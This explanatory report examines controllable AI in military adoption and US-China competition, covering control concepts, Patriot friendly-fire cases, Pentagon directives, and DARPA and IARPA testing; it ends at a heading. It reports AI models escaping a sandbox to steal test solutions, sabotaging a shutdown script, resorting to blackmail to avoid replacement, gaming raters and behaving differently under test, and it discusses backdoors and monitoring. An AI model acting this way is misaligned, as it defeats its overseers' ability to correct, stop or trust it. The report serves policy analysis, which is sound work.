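# Controllable AI as a driver of military adoption and competition between states

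## What controllable AI means to a state, and why it might drive competition

Controllable AI is artificial intelligence whose behaviour people can predict, direct, correct and stop. Armed forces and intelligence services want it because a machine's mistake in their work can kill people or start a war. The United States and China lead the world in AI development, and some writers think that whichever learns to control AI first will gain a large advantage over the other. Others think the two countries would compete just as hard without control. Still others expect the fear of losing control to slow both countries down.

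Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control." In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. The paper defines it broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that it always depends on who holds it and at what level. For example, a general can lose a drone and still control the battle, and a contractor can have full control of a system while the ministry that bought it has very little.

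Controllability covers four narrower terms that are more useful to a state buying AI. Reliability means doing the intended task consistently, including under conditions that testing didn't cover. Governability is the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or shut down the system. Steerability is how readily instructions or further training can set the system's behaviour. Command authority concerns whether the state's, the developer's or the operator's instructions prevail.

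### One swarm, four kinds of control

Suppose an army tells a swarm of forty drones to search a valley for a missing pilot.

Suppose reliability is the swarm's only strength. It covers the whole valley every time, even in fog or under radio jamming. But it has no recall signal, so nobody can bring back a drone that drifts over a border. The search pattern is fixed at the factory, and a software lock that only the manufacturer can lift determines which valleys the drones may enter.

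If a drone swarm is only governable, a monitor flags any drone that strays, and one signal lands them all within seconds. But the swarm still misses half the valley whenever it rains, and no instruction changes how it searches. The manufacturer's staff control the landing signal, and they may use it against the army's wishes.

A drone swarm that is only steerable changes course when someone types an instruction, such as to follow the river and skip the village. It obeys anyone who gains access to the radio link, including the enemy. Its cameras work poorly at dusk. The army cannot tell when a drone malfunctions, and one that has malfunctioned no longer responds to any order, even to land.

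An army can also have undisputed command authority over a bad machine. Its encryption keys prevent the enemy from commanding the swarm, and its contract prevents the manufacturer from doing so, but the army itself can only order the swarm to launch. The swarm then flies a fixed pattern, passes over the pilot and continues until its batteries run out.

The same distinctions appear in real cases. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models inside a sandbox, a sealed environment with no access to the open internet. *The canary in the AI coal mine* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, recounts that the models exploited an unknown software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to fetch the test solutions. They were pursuing the task that OpenAI had given them. Governability failed most plainly, since the breach went unnoticed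 for days.

Command authority was at stake in a dispute earlier that year between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic would not sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use the company's models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, who objected to depending on a supplier that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". His objection concerned who decides how a model is used, so it would apply even if the model were perfectly reliable.

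### Why nobody can read a model's conduct from its code

The systems in these disputes are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a current example. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on up to trillions of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers run the network over massive collections of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights bit by bit until the network predicts the next word well. Further training shapes how it answers people.

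Since late 2024, a growing share of AI progress has come from reinforcement learning, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward when it completes a task, such as solving a coding problem, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including cheating. *Off Target* describes a robotic arm that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human ratings. It instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the raters.

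An engineer who reads a neural network's code learns how the arithmetic runs but almost nothing about what the system will do. Older military software followed explicit rules, so engineers could trace a fault to the code that caused it. In 1991, for example, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud because of an error in its timing software, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers can't trace a neural network's mistakes to a faulty line of code in the same way.

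Training can also instil the wrong goal without anyone noticing. In another experiment that CNAS recounts, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. Similarly, if the missing pilot lay near a road in every training exercise, the drone swarm might have learned to follow roads, and it would pass any test with a road in it. Better cameras and longer range would only make it better at following roads. This is a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

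More testing would be only a partial remedy, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. CNAS reports that on some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this is already a problem for frontier systems, which sometimes behave differently once they recognise a test. A ministry that relies on test results therefore has less assurance than it thinks about how a system will behave in use.

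### Rosenblatt's argument

In his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control* (2025), Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the software and research company AE Studio, bases an argument about national power on these worries. The article opens with an experiment in which Palisade Research, a non-profit laboratory, gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut the model off. In 79 of 100 trials, o3 edited the script so that the shutdown command no longer worked. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered 7 per cent of the time. Rosenblatt also cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read fictitious emails about an engineer's affair and, in 84 per cent of runs, used them for blackmail to avoid being replaced.

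Before 2022, Rosenblatt writes, language models were clever but nearly unusable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) taught them to follow instructions and made ChatGPT possible. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. Rosenblatt counts RLHF as an alignment technique and credits it with trillions of dollars in value. He concludes that the nation that learns to maintain alignment will have AI that "fights for its interests with mechanical precision and superhuman capability", and that the US government and private companies should race to fund alignment research. He cites Chinese plans and an $8.2 billion fund for AI control research as evidence that the Chinese government already thinks this way. By December, however, he described what seems to be the same fund as one for the AI industry in general.

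Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* made a similar case in August 2024, before Rosenblatt did. He has argued it most forcefully, however, and his company does the kind of alignment research he wants governments to fund.

The argument relies heavily on RLHF, which made models do what users asked, and users paid for that. This is evidence about the commercial value of steerability, but not of governability. The shutdown experiment is not encouraging on governability, since Palisade hypothesises that training for success on mathematics and coding problems taught the model to get round constraints. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025), an earlier essay by Rosenblatt, lists ten studies against the idea of an "alignment tax", the performance a developer supposedly gives up for safety. Most of them report better accuracy, better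 reasoning or more helpful answers. By his description, none deals with shutting a system down, and one aims to limit the abilities that a model loses during RLHF. Rosenblatt concedes that not every technique will pay for itself. That concession is important for a military buyer because the off switch may be among the techniques that do not.

The experiments also deserve somewhat less weight. CNAS accepts that critics of a similar blackmail test had reason to call the scenario unrealistic, and notes that misbehaviour has so far been milder in deployed systems than in experiments. But it still counts misbehaviour in a contrived setting as a failure.

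Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) applied the argument to the military in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* They wrote that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI laboratories, without comparable spending on making the systems steerable and secure. They proposed that the government fund neglected alignment research directly, and that major defence AI contracts reserve computing resources for work such as developing shutdown protocols that a model cannot circumvent. They also proposed special zones for AI research on federal land, with alignment requirements from the start.

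By July 2026, Rosenblatt was arguing in *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, which the Hindustan Times carried, that the country that trusts its models most can delegate the most work to them, including the work of building better AI. A year earlier he had treated China's insistence on human control as a strategic strength, but now he presented it as a handicap that holds Chinese systems to the pace of party supervision. The two positions are compatible only if alignment and supervision are different things. Supervision takes time because a person has to watch the system, and alignment, if it worked, would remove that need. Rosenblatt now promises states that they can delegate work without watching it, but a state can rely on that promise only as far as it has evidence that its models are aligned.

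He also assumes that an aligned model would serve the nation. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government can believe it lacks control of a model even when the model closely follows its developer's intentions.

### From control to competition

As an account of how states behave, the argument has four steps: states value control over AI, control lets them deploy it, deployment alarms their rivals, and the rivals respond. Rosenblatt writes mostly about the first two steps. He takes the contest with China as given, so the last two have to come from the study of international relations.

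States plausibly value control over military AI, but this is hard to measure because every defence ministry will claim to value it. A better test is whether a ministry gives up time, money or capability to get it.

Better control could plausibly lead to wider deployment. CNAS points out that organisations now deliberately restrict AI systems: an intelligence tool has access to only some of the data, a planning tool cannot execute its plans, and a hacking tool runs in a sandbox. Each restriction reduces performance, and the loss grows as models improve. Confidence in a model's alignment would let an agency lift these restrictions. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on use. If the main limit turns out to be money, doctrine or old computer systems, better control will change little.

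An arms race is a contest in which states build up military power in response to one another, each trying not to fall behind. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so the second state arms as well and both may end up worse off, although neither meant to attack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons. It argues that when one country develops a new military AI capability, others feel they must match it quickly, and the hurry creates pressure to cut safety testing.

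AI only partly fits the older pattern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars mostly avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. They prefer "technology race", but accept that it may include an arms race in military applications. Industry also produces most of the breakthroughs, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* stresses, so a product launch can alarm a foreign government that has seen no new weapon. AI is also hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues note that rival governments can inspect the same systems and reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

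Control further complicates the security dilemma. Fitting drones with a dependable recall signal should reassure neighbouring states, because it makes an accidental clash less likely. But it also makes the drones safe enough for an army to use, which gives those states a reason to worry. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, and a neighbour that can see the drones but not the recall signal may notice only the increased threat.

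Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state must keep pace with its adversary's arms development to preserve its relative power, and that a state that cannot keep pace may try to disrupt the adversary's programme instead of racing.

### Racing anyway, or holding back together

On the opposing view, states might race to develop AI whether or not they can control it, because it promises power and their rivals are pursuing the same power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) explain American and Chinese investment this way in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. The Korea Times article describes two countries in an arms race that neither will slow, with safety taking second place. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours'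 *China's AI runs on American chips*).

The best documentary support for this view is a sentence in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." If the Pentagon means this, it will not wait until it can control AI before deploying it. But this is a statement of intent, and commanders in the field may trust AI with less than the strategy permits.

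The claim that China will not slow down is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. China could still compete vigorously in drones, intelligence analysis and commercial models.

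The third view applies to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman start from the premise that motivates a race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. A technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. A race raises this danger by pushing each side to finish before adequate control measures exist. Informed governments should therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other side to race, a situation Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. If they are right, each advance in Rosenblatt's programme that makes superintelligence look controllable would, as a side effect, give states less reason to hold back.

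Fear won't restrain governments that don't feel it, though, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction and underestimate the risk. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect a disaster to persuade them. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they call a formal treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and predict that Trump and Xi will negotiate directly after a rogue AI incident that kills people. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so by that standard it was too mild to prompt negotiations.

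## How defence and intelligence bodies specify and measure control

Commanders had practical reasons to want control over automated weapons long before anyone worried about superintelligence. The most immediate is the risk of friendly fire. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also describe a subtler failure, in which an army trains a system on many kinds of terrain but tests and tunes it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the system more closely to European conditions, so it may perform badly in the tropics even though its training covered them.

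Unintended escalation is another worry. An AI system patrolling a tense border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, which might draw its government into a fight it did not choose.

Legal responsibility matters to commanders personally. The law of armed conflict requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. They cannot do either if they don't know what a weapon will attack. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that responsibility for AI-influenced decisions should stay with the chain of command, and warns that faster decisions can obscure who was accountable.

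The enemy will also try to take control away. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, written in 2012, listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, along with human error and faulty code, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Annett and Giordano add corrupted data and tampering with the models. These threats make control harder to design. A radio link lets a commander recall a drone, but the enemy can jam or hijack it. Removing the link prevents this, but then nobody can recall the drone.

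### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, whose timing error led to 28 deaths in 1991, illustrates these worries in combat. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles. The crew can approve each shot themselves or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

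On 23 March, a Patriot battery's software classified a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile heading straight at them. They queried it with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

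The crew could have held their fire, but they had little reason to doubt the screen. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF transponder had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

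A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it, but no one was hurt.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala. This time the software displayed a false ballistic missile track. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was lost, crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistaken launch. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should be prepared to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. According to Scharre, none of the people supervising the system had decided to shoot.

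The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published its findings on Patriot in January 2005. It blamed poor performance of identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, weak links between Patriot and other sensors, and largely automatic operation in which crews learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a mass missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

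Those numbers make even rare errors dangerous. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would be friendly aircraft. A crew that fired on every alert would usually be right, but it would also kill people on its own side.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had spent much of his career on Patriot, was less hopeful that a supervisor could fix the problem. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, because their attention drifts and their skills fade.

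### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012 and was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself, but a person can watch and stop it.

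The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, although this is commonly believed. Commanders and operators might exercise their judgment well before any shot, for example by choosing where a weapon may search for targets and for how long. The wording is flexible enough to cover a torpedo and a drone swarm, but it leaves the Pentagon to interpret "appropriate".

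The testing rules are more concrete. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and have clear procedures for switching it on and off. Engineers must test it again after software changes. These rules cover reliability and governability, and the Patriot system as it was in 2003 would have had difficulty meeting several of them.

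Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart of these decisions and a working group to help programmes through them. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which has long campaigned against such weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to their ethical and legal risks.

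The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base against missile attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot, the system involved in the best-known American case of automated friendly fire, plausibly falls in this category. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, records a legislative provision requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days and to give its reasons.

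Outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is, because they don't know how many weapons, if any, it has rejected. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to comment on any of the particular weapons the outlet asked about.

The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon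 to use it to tighten definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The 2023 text stands until the Pentagon issues a replacement.

### Principles in Washington, London and Brussels

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but for AI in general the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "governable" principle requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a misbehaving system, but it sets no standard for how quickly they must notice a fault or how often the off switch must work. The principles are still in use. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy as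 the way it implements them.

NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in October 2021. Its governability principle closely follows the Pentagon's, including the ability to disengage or deactivate systems. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, dates the latest revision of NATO's principles to July 2024 and quotes their requirement for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO leaves member states to apply the principles to their own forces.

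Britain has gone further in assigning responsibilities. Its Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), issued in November 2024, turns the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles into instructions for staff. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems and escalate the riskiest cases. The Cove notes that JSP 936 asks for "appropriate human oversight", whereas the policy behind it calls for "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. These phrases matter in international talks on autonomous weapons, but "appropriate" and "meaningful" are equally hard to test. No 2026 announcement withdrew the NATO principles or JSP 936.

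American intelligence agencies have had their own AI principles since July 2020, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published six. The principles call for human judgment, especially where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights, and for reliable, secure systems that resist an adversary's influence. They focus more on accuracy, bias and explanation than on shutting a system down. This makes sense for analysts, because an off switch would not stop them from believing a false report, which can do serious damage.

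The 2024 national security framework, which covered both military and intelligence uses of AI, was stricter but is no longer in force. The Biden administration published it alongside National Security Memorandum 25. It prohibited some uses, such as removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and required testing and risk assessment for other high-impact uses. Trump's memorandum rescinded both National Security Memorandum 25 and "associated guidance". EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. The 2020 intelligence principles probably survive because they predate the rescinded memorandum, but every agency must now align its policies with the new one.

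The Trump administration kept the demand for control. Its memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells agencies to prioritise research on all four. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to what the 2020 principles call governable. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the system's intended operating conditions. Control now serves mainly to make sure the state can depend on its AI, whereas in the 2024 framework it served largely to protect people from that AI.

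Pentagon AI projects do not always follow these principles. The GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including target recognition and surveillance tools, from the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, four officials admitted that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody can detect the unintended behaviour that the "governable" principle addresses. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to represent all 378 uses.

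Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. If what a ministry gives up to get control shows how much it values control, the seven vacant posts suggest that the Pentagon places rather little value on this kind. It may still spend heavily on control elsewhere, for example inside individual weapons programmes.

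### Measuring control in the cockpit and the field hospital

The rules above set no general pass mark for control, and methods for measuring it are still being developed. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard ways of testing AI for national security. Government research agencies have been trying out their own ways of measuring control.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to find out whether pilots would come to trust an AI to handle dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. In simulated dogfights in August 2020, an AI agent built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The agent relied on head-on gun attacks that air force training rules forbid because of the risk of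 collision. DARPA then had to find out whether an agent could win while keeping to the rules that human pilots follow.

The next stage used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 test flights for the programme, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16, first in defensive and then in offensive manoeuvres. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

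This is good evidence of reliability under the conditions DARPA chose, but weaker evidence of governability, because a safety pilot was ready to switch the system off and a combat drone would not carry one. Nobody was jamming the aircraft or feeding it false data, either.

DARPA measured pilots' trust separately, in an L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat flew the aircraft, following instructions that an AI had generated. To the pilot under study, in the back seat, the aircraft appeared to be under AI control. That pilot worked on another task while the aircraft manoeuvred, and sensors recorded the pilot's physiological responses. The idea was that a pilot who didn't trust the AI would keep checking what the aircraft was doing instead of staying on task.

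This method is better than a questionnaire, since pilots may claim more trust than they feel. But it doesn't measure whether the AI deserves that trust, so a pilot who calmly ignored dangerous flying by the AI would score well. DARPA published neither trust scores nor the winner when it announced the X-62A dogfights in April 2024, so the public record doesn't show whether the flights made pilots trust the AI more.

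Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its test case is battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first when there are too few medics. Experienced medics may disagree, so researchers can't just count a system's errors. In 2022, DARPA announced a plan to identify the attributes behind trusted medics' choices and build algorithms that match them. Evaluators would then review decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them, and say whether they would delegate to that decision-maker.

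A team led by the software company Kitware published early results in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). The team wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes, such as fairness and moral desert (the idea that a casualty's own conduct should affect their priority). They instructed several small open language models to decide as someone high or low in an attribute would, and scored how well the answers matched. Instructions alone could move the models towards a chosen attribute, and combining several answers to each question improved the overall match.

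The result shows that a model can be steered to imitate a chosen medic's priorities on written scenarios, but not whether those priorities save lives or whether the model would keep to them amid noise and missing information. Someone could also replace an instruction to favour fairness with one to favour officers, so an army would need to control who writes the instructions.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the intelligence agencies' own research body. Its BENGAL programme (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) studies how large language models fail when analysts use them, including through bias, invented facts and attacks that make a model leak or distort information. IARPA wants ways to measure and reduce these faults, and to work safely with models that still have them.

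IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. A poisoned model might read intelligence reports accurately until a particular phrase appears, then give the enemy's preferred answer. The US standards institute NIST gave research teams sets of models, including language models in later rounds, and scored how well their detectors distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. This is one of the few measures of control with a known right answer, because the testers planted the backdoors, but an enemy may use kinds of backdoor that the testers did not think of.

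### Why a human in the loop may not be in control

All these programmes leave the final decision to people, at least for now. Two studies suggest how much that decision depends on the machine's advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly tested they said the AI was.

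Participants who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and descriptions of the AI as well tested also affected how people used its advice. The middle group is the most worrying for an army, because a short course on a new system might turn sceptical recruits into overconfident ones. But the participants were members of the public, and soldiers who practise identifying aircraft for months may behave differently.

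*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments on simulated decisions to kill, one with 135 people in person and another with 423 online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a strike can cause. Participants then saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They had to remember how a particular image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with each choice at random.

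When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in about 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. The robot's advice contained no information, and following it lowered their accuracy from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, and the most humanlike virtual robot had only modestly more than the least humanlike.

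The task was designed to be uncertain, and it makes sense to consult an adviser when your memory is poor. Participants also had little chance to learn that this adviser was useless, whereas a military crew could study a system's record. But the Patriot crews of 2003 had some record to study, and their training taught them to trust the system.

Having a "human in the loop" therefore does not guarantee control. The person needs enough time to decide, a source of information other than the machine, and the ability to stop it. The crew that shot down the Tornado could stop the machine, but they had about a minute to decide and almost no independent information. Advisory systems raise a further difficulty because they also select what the commander sees. Annett and Giordano point out that commanders then judge the options an algorithm has ranked instead of the raw situation. A commander who rejects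 every option may still never learn about one the algorithm left out.

The label may also apply to a weapon for only part of its flight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may switch between attacks that a person authorises and those it carries out itself. They propose that governments choose which systems to scrutinise more closely based on whether they rely on machine learning with risks such as misidentifying targets, and whether they help decide on lethal force. Under that rule, having a person approve the strike would not exempt a system.

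American doctrine is already moving away from human approval of each action. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, but it has not released the document. Bloomberg saw the text. Its report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be true today, since the document is partly about future systems.

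Monitoring an AI system is harder than approving its actions, because crews must notice a mistake and stop it before it takes effect. Armies could measure how well crews do this by adding false alarms to exercises and recording how many they catch and how quickly.

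## Whether better control speeds up military deployment

Even if an army knew exactly how often its crews miss a machine's mistakes, it would still have to decide how many mistakes to accept. A simple rule, with numbers invented for illustration, shows what goes into that decision.

Suppose an AI system works as intended with probability p. The army gains B when it works and loses L when it fails, so using it is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. Waiting also has a value, W, which is negative if delay does harm. The army should deploy the system when

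pB − (1 − p)L > W, or equivalently, p > (L + W) / (B + L).

| Use | B | L | W | The system must work more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a routine report | 10 | 5 | 0 | 33% of the time |
| Picking targets, with no hurry | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90% of the time |
| Picking targets while a rival catches up | 10 | 90 | −40 | 50% of the time |

An army requires high reliability before it lets a system pick targets, because a mistake can kill friendly troops or civilians. A rival's progress lowers the reliability it requires. For example, if a system worked only 60 per cent of the time, the army would still deploy it if the average loss were 30 from deploying and 40 from waiting.

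Better control and fiercer competition can therefore both speed up deployment. Control research raises p to the level required for deployment, while competition lowers that level. The risks to anyone near the weapon are very different. Over 1,000 uses, a system that control research had raised to 95 per cent would fail about 50 times, while the 60 per cent system would fail about 400 times.

If control research were the main cause of faster deployment, evidence of better control should appear before systems go into service. If competition were the main cause, systems should go into service faster without such evidence, and militaries should shorten slow steps such as testing. Nobody knows the probability that a system will stay under control, so an army acts on an estimate, which a confident supplier can raise without improving the system.

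### InstructGPT and the value of following instructions

The clearest case of control leading to adoption is commercial. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was good at continuing a text but bad at doing what people asked. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might write more requests of the same kind. OpenAI's researchers used RLHF to address this and published the result, InstructGPT, in March 2022. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly.

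People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time. By then, OpenAI had made the InstructGPT models the default for customers building products on its technology.

The InstructGPT result is good evidence that steerability can matter more to users than size, but it provides little evidence about weapons. The contractors were judging text on a screen, where a bad answer did almost no harm. A model that follows instructions better also does so for any user, including one with harmful aims. The researchers found that InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it.

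### The AI Action Plan and what it paid for

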